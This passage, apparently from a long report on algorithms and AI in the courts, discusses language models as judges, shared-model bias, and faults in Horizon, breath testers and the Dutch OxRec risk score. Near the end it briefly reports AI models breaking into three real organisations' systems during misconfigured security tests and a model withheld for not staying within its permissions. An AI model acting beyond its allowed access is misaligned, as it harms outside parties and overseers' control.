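One argument for formalism is that the defendant's likeability had no bearing on the legal question in the war crimes appeal. A judge who gives likeable defendants the benefit of the doubt is harder on unlikeable ones with an equally good case, and may well find people of his or her own background easier to like. Applying the law strictly also lets people know in advance how it will treat them. As Coan and Surden (2025) point out, formalists since Jeremy Bentham have hoped to make law more predictable by limiting judges' subjectivity, and the seeming neutrality of language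 models recalls that hope.

Posner is unconvinced. The students had followed precedent too, and according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked in an April 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" No legislature foresees every case, so an experienced judge may bend a rule that would produce an injustice. Posner argues that models can't easily learn this from court opinions, because opinions present judges as simply applying the law. If judges rarely publish their real reasons for bending a rule, giving models better instructions may not help either.

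The disagreement is over whether judges are right to depart from the rules when they do. If they did so to avoid injustice, different judges should tend to depart from the rules in the same cases. The car accident experiment offers little support for this, since the judges' decisions were inconsistent and some contained plain errors of fact or law. The New York bail study also found that judges predicted worse on average when they departed from their own habits. Still, an experiment that scores every departure from the rule as a mistake can't show whether any were justified.

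Sentencing poses a different problem for the formalist because the law often requires judges to consider remorse or hardship to a defendant's family. A model that ignored these factors would apply the law badly. The appeal experiments can't show how a model would handle that kind of discretion.

Models aren't always formalist. Arbel (2026), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, found that they reproduce ordinary people's judgements even where these diverge from legal doctrine. When judging negligence, for instance, they gave more weight to what other people normally do than to the costs and benefits of a precaution. Models may apply textbook law when asked to decide an appeal but follow common opinion when asked what is reasonable.

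Formalism is only part of impartiality. Sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's rulings in Posner and Saran's experiment, but the same model's guilt ratings rose by more than a point when the incriminating evidence came last.

### The same leaning in every court

People who make legal decisions have different leanings. If one prosecutor in an office of five charges people on thin evidence, about a fifth of the suspects are worse off, and a supervisor can find the problem by comparing the five. But if all five start from memos written by the same model and accept its default of charging on thin evidence, every suspect is worse off, and the supervisor can't detect the problem by comparing the prosecutors with each other.

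A shared model reduces noise but leaves bias in place. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), models and people answered twenty-five questions about what is reasonable. The models' typical answers were often close to people's, but they clustered tightly while people's were widely spread. The Polish cases show something similar. By a rough calculation from Bessis and colleagues' statistics, after allowing for order and the provisional rating, the case itself accounts for over 90% of the variation in GPT-5.2's ratings, compared with about a quarter for people. Both models' average ratings barely changed at a lower temperature, so lowering it doesn't correct a shared leaning.

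Such a leaning would also be harder to detect from court records. The bail studies relied on differences between lenient and strict judges, which would disappear if every judge followed the same model. An appeal court that consulted the same model might repeat the error it was supposed to correct.

Researchers can test a model before any court uses it, and on a larger scale than a human judge would tolerate. They could not, for example, ask one prosecutor to write 140,000 memos. A developer who finds a fault can correct it everywhere the model is used, though an update can introduce a new fault just as widely.

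Courts could use different models instead of all using the same one, but then the result might depend on which product a court had bought. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, argues that choosing a model has become an exercise of legal judgement. He works for Filevine, which sells legal software, so he has an interest in buyers taking that choice seriously, but the table of scores on the car accident problem supports his claim.

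A judge could also make the decision and use a model only to check it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes training a system on past cases so that a judge can see whether a new ruling is consistent with them. This would help catch erratic judges, but it would also flag a judge who departed from a prejudice that the past rulings shared.

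## How faults enter the devices courts rely on, and why they stay hidden

When researchers compare judges with a formula, they test the formula as they wrote it, but courts use a device built from it. One person decides exactly what the device should compute, another writes the code, and others adjust it, install it and keep it running for years. Any of them can introduce a fault, even if the formula is sound.

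### What counts as one speeding offence

Speeding looks like the easiest offence to automate, since a program only has to compare two numbers. Shay, Hartzog and colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, presented at Stanford Law School in April 2013 (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). A sensor in a car recorded its speed over an hour-long commute. Fifty-two programmers, working separately, then each wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre.

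The researchers told one group of programmers to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent. A third group worked from a detailed specification that had passed a legal review. Everyone used the same speed readings and limits, but their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. The programs based on the specification varied less but still produced different results.

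For example, suppose the sensor records the car's speed every second, and the driver breaks a limit of 100 km/h three times: at 103 for two minutes, at 104 for one minute and at 115 for 30 seconds. A program that penalises every reading above the limit issues 210 tickets. One that treats each unbroken stretch as a single offence issues three. If the programmer also allows a margin of 10 km/h, as a police officer might, the driver gets one ticket, while a margin of 20 km/h would mean no tickets.

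Each of these programs does what its author intended, so none has a bug. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the choices the programmers faced, such as whether consecutive readings are one offence or many, and whether speeding for longer is a worse offence. An officer with a speed gun can't track a car continuously, so lawmakers had little reason to settle these questions.

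The programmers had no legal training, and a real traffic department would notice 210 tickets for one commute, but it might not notice that its program issues three tickets where the next town's issues one. A later paper, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), argued that governments should deliberately preserve some inefficiency because people are better than automated systems at judging an act in its context. The experiment also supports the more modest remedy of having lawyers settle the details before anyone writes code.

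### Horizon and the missing money

Horizon, the accounting software that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999, had ordinary coding errors that led to terrible consequences. Fujitsu and its subsidiary ICL built and operated it. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office demanded that they cover any shortfall.

The Horizon software kept a running total of the cash a branch should hold, and the subpostmaster regularly compared this with the cash there. If Horizon recorded the same delivery twice, the expected total was too high and money seemed to be missing. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, the screen stopped responding while somebody was recording a transfer of £8,000, so they pressed Enter several more times. Horizon recorded £32,000, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

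Mr Justice Fraser described this bug and many others in a December 2019 High Court judgment, in a case subpostmasters had brought against the Post Office. He found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years.

Many subpostmasters who could neither explain a shortfall nor pay it signed accounts stating that the cash was there. Prosecutors could then charge them with false accounting, and some pleaded guilty in the hope of avoiding prison or a theft charge. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted over 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office brought about 700 of these prosecutions itself, so the organisation that wanted the money also investigated the suspects and decided whether to charge them. English law presumed that a computer was working properly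 unless there was evidence to the contrary.

Fujitsu's engineers knew of bugs in Horizon from its early days. In 2010, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed one that had disrupted the accounts of about 60 branches. According to a note of the meeting, news of the bug could affect court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing Horizon's figures. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, concluded in the first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or at least should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate.

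A duplicated entry is a software fault, and the Post Office could have corrected the account and apologised. It led to convictions because people demanded the money, prosecuted those who didn't have it, and withheld what they knew about the bugs. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament passed legislation quashing most of the others in 2024.

### Calibrating the breath testers

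A breath tester with faultless code can still give wrong readings if technicians calibrate it incorrectly. To calibrate it, they test a sample of known alcohol concentration and adjust the machine until it shows the right value. The sample is often vapour from a solution of alcohol and water heated to 34°C, and each extra degree adds about 6.5% to the alcohol in the vapour.

Suppose the vapour should give a reading of 0.100, but the solution is one degree too cool, so the true value is about 0.094. A technician who doesn't know this will set the machine to show 0.100, and every later reading will be about 6.5% too high. A driver whose true level is 0.076 will get a reading of 0.081, just over the usual American limit of 0.08.

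New Jersey required technicians calibrating breath-test machines to check the temperature of the calibration solution with a separate thermometer. Prosecutors accused a state police sergeant, who had calibrated machines in five counties, of skipping this check. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the state's Supreme Court held that results from machines calibrated without the check were not reliable enough to use as evidence, which put 20,667 people's tests in doubt. Eileen Cassidy, who brought the case, had pleaded guilty based on her reading.

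In Massachusetts the problem lay in the state laboratory that certified breath testers. In 2017 a judge accepted that the device was sound, but found that for several years the laboratory had lacked proper written procedures for calibrating it. It then emerged that the laboratory had withheld hundreds of records from defence lawyers, including records of failed calibrations. In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the state's highest court excluded results from between June 2011 and April 2019, with narrow exceptions, and allowed about 27,000 people to challenge their convictions.

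Nobody knows how many of these readings were wrong. A machine can be accurate even if the technician skipped the check, and nobody can retest a breath from 2013. The courts in both states decided that the prosecution could not rely on a reading without showing that the machine had been properly calibrated.

### A risk score with its formulas swapped

The Dutch probation service's risk score, OxRec, went wrong during installation. Researchers at Oxford University had developed it in 2016 from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The service adopted it in April 2018, according to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of its algorithms. Probation officers had to complete it whenever they advised prosecutors or judges about a suspect or an offender. In 2023 and 2024 they used it over 43,500 times a year.

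In 2025 the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined the service's program code and found three software errors that had been there since 2018. It published its findings in February 2026 in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms").

In the most serious error, somebody had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for everybody else. As a result, the tool rated prisoners as less likely to reoffend than the correct formula would have, and everybody else as more likely. A second error classed people who had spent less than six months in custody as non-prisoners. Because of the swap, they got the prisoners' formula anyway, so the two errors cancelled out for them.

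The third was a wrong number for drug misuse, 0.512 instead of 0.571, in the formula for any reoffending. OxRec adds up a number for each of a person's answers and uses the total as an exponent. Misusing drugs should therefore multiply the estimated rate of reoffending by about 1.77, but the service's version multiplied it by about 1.67. Someone reading the code would have no reason to suspect 0.512 without looking up the published figure.

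Other problems came from adapting a Swedish tool to Dutch cases. Before adopting OxRec, the service asked its developer to test it on 15,401 Dutch people. Its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, and it greatly overestimated the risk of reoffending. The developer corrected this by lowering everyone's prediction by the same factor. The average prediction then matched the actual rate of reoffending, but the weight of each answer was still based on data from Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009.

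The definitions had changed too. In the Swedish data, people counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch service also counted volunteering and looking after one's children. The Inspectorate found such differences in 11 of the 13 factors.

The Dutch version also left out two of the original factors. Using a person's migration background would have been unlawful discrimination, so the software gave everyone 30.75% of the points for it, matching the share of Swedish prisoners who had such a background. Severe mental illness was missing from the Dutch data, so the software treated everybody as free of it. An officer assessing a man with psychosis had no way to enter that fact, and the man's score came out too low. Dropping a factor properly means refitting all the weights without it, which the service never did.

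To measure the combined effect, the inspectors ran all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through both the service's version and the intended one, then compared the resulting risk categories (low, medium or high).

| Category in the service's version | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

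The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), loosely describes this as misjudging the risk in about a quarter of recommendations. The figure for any reoffending is 21%, and it is a share of possible combinations of answers, not of real people. Some combinations are far more common than others. The swap lowered risk scores for people with six months or longer in custody, a group that covers three of the tool's four options for time in custody. If suspects and people with short sentences make up much of the real caseload, scores may have been too high more often than the simulation suggests.

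The comparison also measures agreement with the original OxRec, so a prediction that was the "same as intended" could still have been wrong about what the person went on to do. Because the original takes account of migration background, some of the 21% consists of departures from a version that the Dutch service could not lawfully have used.

OxRec's defenders can fairly say that the swap was a fault of local installation. The Inspectorate found the software errors in the probation service's own system and expressly made no judgement on the scientific quality of the algorithms. The developer's role in the other problems is less clear-cut, because the developer carried out the Dutch recalibration and supplied the figure of 30.75%.

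### Seven years without a proper check

The probation service might have caught all these faults if it had retrained OxRec on the data it had been collecting since 2018, or tested its software against the published formula. But it had no plans for regular validation. No single person or committee was responsible for the algorithms, and what expertise existed was scattered across three probation organisations.

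Outside criticism didn't lead to a check either. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. According to Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec*, he had studied the research behind the tool and concluded that using it meant accepting wide margins of error. The service replied that the tool didn't ask about ethnicity, and that the neighbourhood score changed predictions by only 0 to 2% on average. If the effect was that small, it is unclear why the service kept the score. The Inspectorate found that the service had taken no steps since then to measure or reduce any discrimination.

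The inspectors told the service about their first findings in July 2025. The service repaired the swap that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public. At the usual rate, it would have made roughly 25,000 more assessments between July and February, some of them before the repair. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, the government explains that stopping sooner would not have been responsible, because staff first needed new working arrangements to protect the quality of their advice. During the pause, officers have relied on their own structured assessments, which colleagues check, according to the ministry's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026).

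The harm is impossible to measure. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the probation service's director told Dutch television she couldn't rule out that the tool had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend’* (2026), State Secretary Claudia van Bruggen answered no when asked whether there were known cases of people who had demonstrably received heavier punishments because of the algorithms.

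The absence of proven cases of harm is weak reassurance, because none would be expected even if the tool had done harm. In its letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the ministry itself accepts that nobody can now establish whether officers would have given different advice with correct scores. Officers combined the score with their own judgement, and nobody can reconstruct that judgement afterwards.

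### Why the errors looked normal

Most of the wrong outputs in these cases were believable. A 34% risk of reoffending looks as plausible as 39%. In the Dutch simulation, the average underestimate for any reoffending was 4.9 percentage points and the average overestimate was 6.2. If OxRec had reported a risk of 300%, someone would have noticed the same day. A breath reading of 0.081 is ordinary for someone who has been drinking. Even the missing thousands in Horizon's accounts seemed plausible to investigators, since some people who handle cash do steal it.

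Users also get little feedback. Dutch probation officers often don't find out whether the people they assess reoffend, which was one of the service's reasons for wanting an algorithm. The service could have compared predictions with outcomes, but it might still have missed the swap. Suppose 45% of 1,000 prisoners and 30% of 1,000 other people reoffend, while the faulty tool predicts 40% and 35%. The predicted and actual totals are both 750, so the error shows up only if someone checks the two groups separately.

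In most of the simulated combinations OxRec's estimate was too low, and a defendant whose score is too low is unlikely to complain. Defendants whose scores were too high had a reason to object, but they would have needed to know that something was wrong, and they saw only a percentage and a category in a report. The probation officers saw little more, because their software didn't show how much each answer had contributed.

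The service's three tools for male sex offenders do show officers the points for each answer, and the Inspectorate found no errors in their programming. These tools are also much simpler, so showing the points may not be the reason for that result. Officers could still misread the risk category, because "high" begins at a 19.6% risk on one of the tools, the STATIC-99R, and at 50% on OxRec's scale for any reoffending. The STATIC-99R shows officers the points and the category, but not the percentage.

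### Secrecy, guilty pleas and concealment

The swap in OxRec stayed hidden even though the tool's formulas and weights had been public for years, so secrecy, the usual explanation for hidden faults, doesn't fit. A statistician working for the defence could have entered a client's answers into the published formula, got a different percentage and asked why. Dutch judges referred to OxRec in at least 97 published rulings, yet the swap remained. Outsiders can use a published formula to criticise the design, as Van Dijck did, but to find out whether the installed software matches it, someone has to inspect that software or run test cases through it.

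Secrecy mattered much more in the other cases. A subpostmaster could see the figures for only one branch, while Fujitsu held the error logs that would have shown the same fault in dozens of others. A driver in Massachusetts couldn't tell from a printout with a single number on it that calibrations had failed. Access can lead to corrections. In 2008, after experts had examined the source code of New Jersey's breath tester, the state's Supreme Court ordered that an error be corrected because it could affect the result when a driver gave a third sample.

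Guilty pleas also help keep faults hidden. A defendant faced with a device's result and a lawyer's warning about the likely sentence may sensibly plead guilty, and then no court tests the evidence. The conviction can even make the device look more reliable, because it seems to confirm the result.

These obstacles can hide a fault from people who would correct it if they knew, but other faults stay hidden because people who know about them conceal them. Nothing in the Dutch findings suggests that the probation service knew of the swapped formulas before the inspectors told it, and routine testing would probably have exposed them in 2018. At the Post Office, more testing would not have been enough, because people already knew of bugs and kept the information from those they were prosecuting. In Massachusetts, the laboratory's own tests had found the failures, and defendants needed the records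 of those tests.

The months after July 2025 fall somewhere between the two. The inspectors had informed the ministry too, and the service started repairs and eventually stopped using the tool, so this was hardly a cover-up. But a judge who read an OxRec percentage in a report that August would have wanted to know what the inspectors had found.

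## The argument that haphazard development makes devices less trustworthy than people

A judge who learned in August 2025 that somebody had swapped OxRec's formulas would have had good reason to ignore its percentages. Some critics go further. They think courts should be wary of many devices before anyone has found a fault in them, because developers build and test them so haphazardly. Set out step by step, the argument is:

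1. A device deserves trust only if it has a tested record in the conditions where people use it, or if its makers followed a disciplined method that makes serious faults unlikely.
2. Many current devices have neither.
3. Human judges err too, but in familiar ways that institutions have long experience of checking.
4. A fault in a device can recur in every case the device handles, while a judge's fault affects only that judge's cases.
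5. For now, therefore, such devices deserve less trust than people.

The premises come from different writers, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

### Where the premises come from

The demand for a tested record goes back at least to the philosopher Moor's *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). Moor thought computers might one day make some important decisions better than people, but that "the computer says so" should carry no weight unless somebody has rigorously tested its competence. The evidence could be the computer's record of past decisions, the justifications it gives or an analysis of its program. Moor thought a good enough record was sufficient by itself, and that analysing the program helped most when the other evidence was missing.

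Engineers have their own reasons for asking how people made a device. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), a set of essays he submitted with his resignation, explains why software is less reliable than other engineering products. In most physical systems, a small change in the input makes a small change in the output. A bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will also hold 15, so an engineer can learn a great deal from a few tests. If a machine has only a few states, the engineer can test them all. A large program has far too many states for that, and changing a single character of its input can change the result completely.

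Programmers therefore work by trial and error, according to Parnas. They expect the first version to be wrong, and release the program when they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy their managers. Users then report the remaining bugs. This works tolerably well for a word processor, whose users can see when it loses a page, but badly for a risk score, because its errors usually look plausible and the people who use it seldom learn what happened next.

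Ten years earlier, Weizenbaum (1975), another computer scientist, had described programs that people build "without plan". When part of such a program fails, the programmer patches it until the visible trouble goes away. Nobody has a general theory of the whole program, so people can learn how its parts affect each other only piecemeal, by experiment.

Mystal argues against current AI in the courts because private companies develop it for profit and can change their closed products in secret. Congress has passed no law on developing AI for the courts. He also complains that his evidence on COMPAS comes from journalists in 2016, because he knows of no later study by the government. Academic researchers have since reanalysed the Broward County data, but their work does not replace regular checks in the other places that use the tool.

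The idea that human errors are easier to manage comes from *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025). People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge or when they are tired, and they often know when they are out of their depth. Institutions have adapted to this. Hospital staff count the instruments after an operation, and appeal courts review trials. A language model, by contrast, may make an absurd mistake on an easy question and sound just as confident as when it is right. Even in January 2025, Schneier and Sanders acknowledged some similarities. For instance, survey respondents, like language models, are sensitive to the wording of a question.

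A device can repeat the same fault across many cases. The swap in OxRec, for example, affected assessments all over the Netherlands for seven years, which no single careless probation officer could have done.

### How little a clean test proves

Suppose a county wants its pretrial staff to use a language model to find missed hearings in court files. The staff pick 300 old files at random, check them by hand and find that the model got every one right.

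If the model's true error rate is *p*, and its errors are independent of each other, the chance of no errors in *n* files is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this formula the rule of three, and it gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. For 300 clean tests, the limit is 1%.

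A model that was wrong in more than 1% of files would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The probability that the model's error rate is below 1% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how reliable the staff had reason to think the model was beforehand. So it still matters how the developers built it.

An error rate of 1% would mean about 435 errors a year at the Dutch probation service, which used OxRec over 43,500 times a year. To bring the limit down to one error in 10,000, the county would need 30,000 tests without an error. A single error among the 300 files would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

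The limit is also higher for any smaller group. If 30 of the 300 files concern people who needed an interpreter, the clean result only shows that the error rate for them is probably below about 10%. And if the staff had reworded ten files 30 times each, they would have 300 answers but perhaps only ten independent tests, and the limit would be about 26%.

These figures apply only to cases like the ones in the test. If the county starts scanning handwritten records, or the developer updates the model, the 300 results may no longer be relevant. *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Thompson, 1985) points out that testers can also overlook a whole kind of case. People who test a system with simulated cases usually describe those cases in the same terms as its designers did, so they can't discover that the designers left something out. Thompson's example is an American missile warning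 system that raised an alert in 1960 after its radar picked up echoes from the rising moon. The system met its specification, but the specification was inadequate.

Simple risk scores are easier to check. Dutch inspectors ran every possible combination of answers through OxRec, so they could count exactly how often the installed program departed from the intended formula. Testing whether the formula predicts well is a separate task that requires outcomes, including those of people whom judges detained. Some tools have a substantial record here too, since the PSA's developers checked it on 500,000 cases. At least some devices in the courts therefore have a record or a disciplined method behind them. A language model is much harder to check, because nobody can run every possible case file through it.

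### How developers build and test AI models

Developers of a language model choose its training text and a measure of success, and a program then adjusts a vast set of numbers until the model does well on that measure. No programmer writes the rule by which the model weighs a confession. Developers may do their work very carefully, but they can't read the finished numbers as an engineer reads a drawing. When they find a fault, they can train the model further or give it new instructions, but either may have side effects. In the Polish guilt-rating experiment, telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its answer made it more sensitive to the order of the evidence.

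Parnas saw a similar problem in the AI programs of his day. Their makers added a rule whenever they found a case that the existing rules didn't cover, which made the programs' behaviour hard to predict. He trusted such programs even less than ordinary badly structured ones. Developers train today's models instead of writing their rules by hand, so his criticism doesn't apply directly, but they still often learn what a model will do only by trying it.

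That makes the tests important, and some prominent ones have turned out to be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, which would make their scores too high. Epoch AI, a research organisation, corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its own mathematics benchmark (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). A test of whether a model reads a police file fairly would be much harder to get right, because experts can't agree on the right answer as readily as they usually can in programming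 and mathematics.

Developers have also made mistakes in setting up their tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

But people know about these failures largely because the companies published them, whereas the Post Office didn't publish Horizon's bugs. The companies have also slowed down, even though this set back their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Dario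 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

Companies adopted most of these measures voluntarily and can withdraw them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The measures also address dangers such as hacking, so they would do little to reassure a defendant whose prosecutor uses a model to screen cases. A court would need something closer to what engineers call a *safety case*, a written, evidence-backed argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. For the county with the 300 files, the safety case would specify the model version, the kind of file, the error rate for each group and who must repeat the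 tests after an update.

### Whether measured results make origins irrelevant

The most direct objection is that how a device was made shouldn't matter if it does the job better than the alternative. Woods argues in *Robophobia* that the crucial question is whether an algorithm outperforms current methods, not whether it has flaws. He thinks people are biased against machines, tolerating enormous risks from each other but almost none from a robot. Patients, for example, often prefer a human doctor even after researchers tell them the computer is more effective.

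Moor would largely agree. If a man keeps picking winning horses, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. But Moor distinguished betting, where the result shows who was right, from decisions with what he called fuzzy standards. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" and "incorrect" grades, so judging the grading means looking at the professor's reasons. Sentencing is more like grading, while predicting missed hearings is fairly close to betting on horses, except that nobody can observe whether detained people would have missed theirs.

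A machine can pass a test of this second kind too. Moor's example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections and could explain which rules it had applied. Experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules that produced its advice, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

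The Polish examiners found basic legal errors in language models' answers that looked sound at a glance, so persuasiveness is not a safe measure of reliability. This is a problem for *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019), which argues that if software could one day write persuasive enough legal opinions, people should accept AI judges as no less reliable than human ones. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) notes that some commentators think law is too indeterminate for anyone to show that robot judges are more accurate, while others think it might be possible but don't say precisely how. Hasday tries to explain how it could be done.

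Even where results are measurable, the comparison has to be fair. Woods cites Tesla's figures of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its semi-autonomous features on, against one per 492,000 miles for American driving in general, a nearly sevenfold difference. But a person was supervising the Tesla, and drivers may use the features mainly on easy roads, so the figures don't show how much safer the machine is in the same conditions. A vendor's comparison of a risk score with a county's judges can have the same weakness.

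Woods is right that a good record in the conditions of use should outweigh an untidy history. The first premise already allows for this, since it requires only a record or a disciplined method. His objection works against people who would reject a well-tested tool because of how it began, but it doesn't justify trusting a tool that nobody has tested where courts use it.

### Whether judges are any less haphazard

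Politicians appoint some judges and voters elect others, and no judge has to predict the outcomes of 300 old bail cases before starting. Thompson, who thought no special-purpose system should dispense criminal justice on its own, conceded that society doesn't really test its judges for good sense either. It trains and examines them in law but assumes they will notice whatever matters in a case. Weizenbaum also remarked that people can put together houses, cities and national economic policies as haphazardly as programs.

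Mystal describes American justice as systematically unfair to Black people and calls the decision between human and AI judges "a choice between evils". He also cites a 2025 study in which all groups preferred judges who relied only on their own expertise, but Black participants gave judges who consulted AI higher fairness ratings than white and Hispanic participants did. That is understandable if they expect less from judges who decide without AI.

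The usual reply, that human failings are at least familiar and that courts have ways to deal with them, is only partly convincing, because people can know a kind of error well and still have no effective way to correct it. Appeals rarely catch noise, and centuries of experience didn't stop judges in New York from releasing very risky defendants while jailing safer ones.

Judges do have one advantage that doesn't depend on institutions. Thompson argues that a person can consider a fact that normally has no bearing on the decision, as someone watching the radar in 1960 might have thought of the moon. A fixed formula can't do this. But judges also see exceptions where there are none, so their advantage may be smaller on average than a well-chosen example suggests.

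The premise about repeated faults offers a better reason to treat people and devices differently. Suppose a region has 100 judges, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious fault that spoils all their decisions. On average one judge will have such a fault, and the chance that five or more do is about 1 in 300. If all 100 judges instead follow one device with the same 1% chance of a serious fault, the expected number of bad decisions doesn't change, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that every decision in the region is bad.

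So repetition gives us reason to fear a disaster, but not to expect more errors on average. The contrast between devices and judges is also less sharp in real courts, because judges' faults aren't independent. In the Philadelphia and Miami bail studies, both Black and white judges applied a harsher standard to Black defendants. Once someone finds a fault in a shared device, a single repair can fix it everywhere. A court system could also introduce a device in only a few courts at first, which would limit the damage and let researchers compare those courts with the ones that don't use it.

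### What disciplined engineering can do

Airliners depend on software, and flying is very safe. The systems that control nuclear weapons have had false alarms, but none led to a loss in 50 years, according to *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019), a report for the Nautilus Institute. Leveson, a safety engineer, mostly credits a very conservative approach to design, and worries that future designers will be tempted by newer and less trustworthy techniques.

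These successes are a problem for the view that software is untrustworthy by nature, but not for the argument from haphazard development, whose first premise accepts a disciplined method as grounds for trust. The argument then depends on whether anyone applies such a method to courtroom devices, as they do to aircraft. Parnas reports that even a minor change to a military aircraft's software required extensive ground testing, followed by flights in conditions close to battle. The Dutch probation service, by contrast, had no plans to validate OxRec regularly.

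Disciplined development is also slow. In 1977 two US Navy research centres asked Parnas to rebuild one of the Navy's programs using the best academic methods. They expected the work to take two to four years, but it was still unfinished in 1985. The project showed that the methods reduce errors and the need for testing but eliminate neither. Parnas added that good design depends on experience with similar systems. Makers of AI legal assistants mostly lack that experience, though makers of breath testers have it. If a court demands documents showing careful engineering, it could easily receive them for a device that wasn't carefully engineered.

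Aviation has two further advantages that courts couldn't easily gain by spending more. A plane crash is obvious and leaves wreckage in which investigators can look for the cause, but when a wrong score keeps a man in prison eight months too long, there is nothing comparable to investigate. People also agree on what an aircraft should do, whereas a risk tool's designers have to decide how many harmless people a court may jail to prevent one crime. Moor thought computers should never choose people's basic goals and values. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that they can't be kept out of that choice, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. If so, even careful engineers could build a device that reliably carries out a policy nobody openly adopted. The speeding experiment suggests that a legally reviewed specification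 would partly help, since programmers who worked from one disagreed less.

### Whether algorithms are easier to repair

Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the New York bail study, defends algorithms on different grounds. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, a 2019 article in the New York Times, he compared two of his own studies. He and a colleague had to send out thousands of invented job applications to show that employers discriminated by race, but his team could find racial bias in a health care algorithm by analysing its data and outputs. He argued that an algorithm's owner can then change it, whereas nobody knows how to rid an employer of prejudice. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and two co-authors made a similar argument about the law in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They said algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect and prove if regulators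 require companies to keep the right records.

Audits of devices can also reveal faults in people. *A Line in the Sand*, a policy brief by Adler, Antoine and Varshney from the Center for Justice Innovation, observes that when a model does badly with certain groups, it is often because it learned from records of unequal treatment by people. Testing the model might therefore help a court find its own biases.

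All this shows that somebody could find and repair the faults, but with OxRec nobody did for seven years. Mullainathan and his co-authors say the benefits depend on regulation, so supporters of the argument from haphazard development can accept nearly all of their paper and add that this regulation mostly doesn't exist.

Repairs can also create new problems. Parnas noted that this happens often, because programmers can't remember everything that depends on the part they are changing. The developer of a points-based checklist can manage this by rerunning every combination of answers after changing a number. The county has to start its 300 tests again after a change to a language model. The claim that machines are easier to repair than people is therefore most convincing for the simplest machines.

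### Whether the distrust should be permanent

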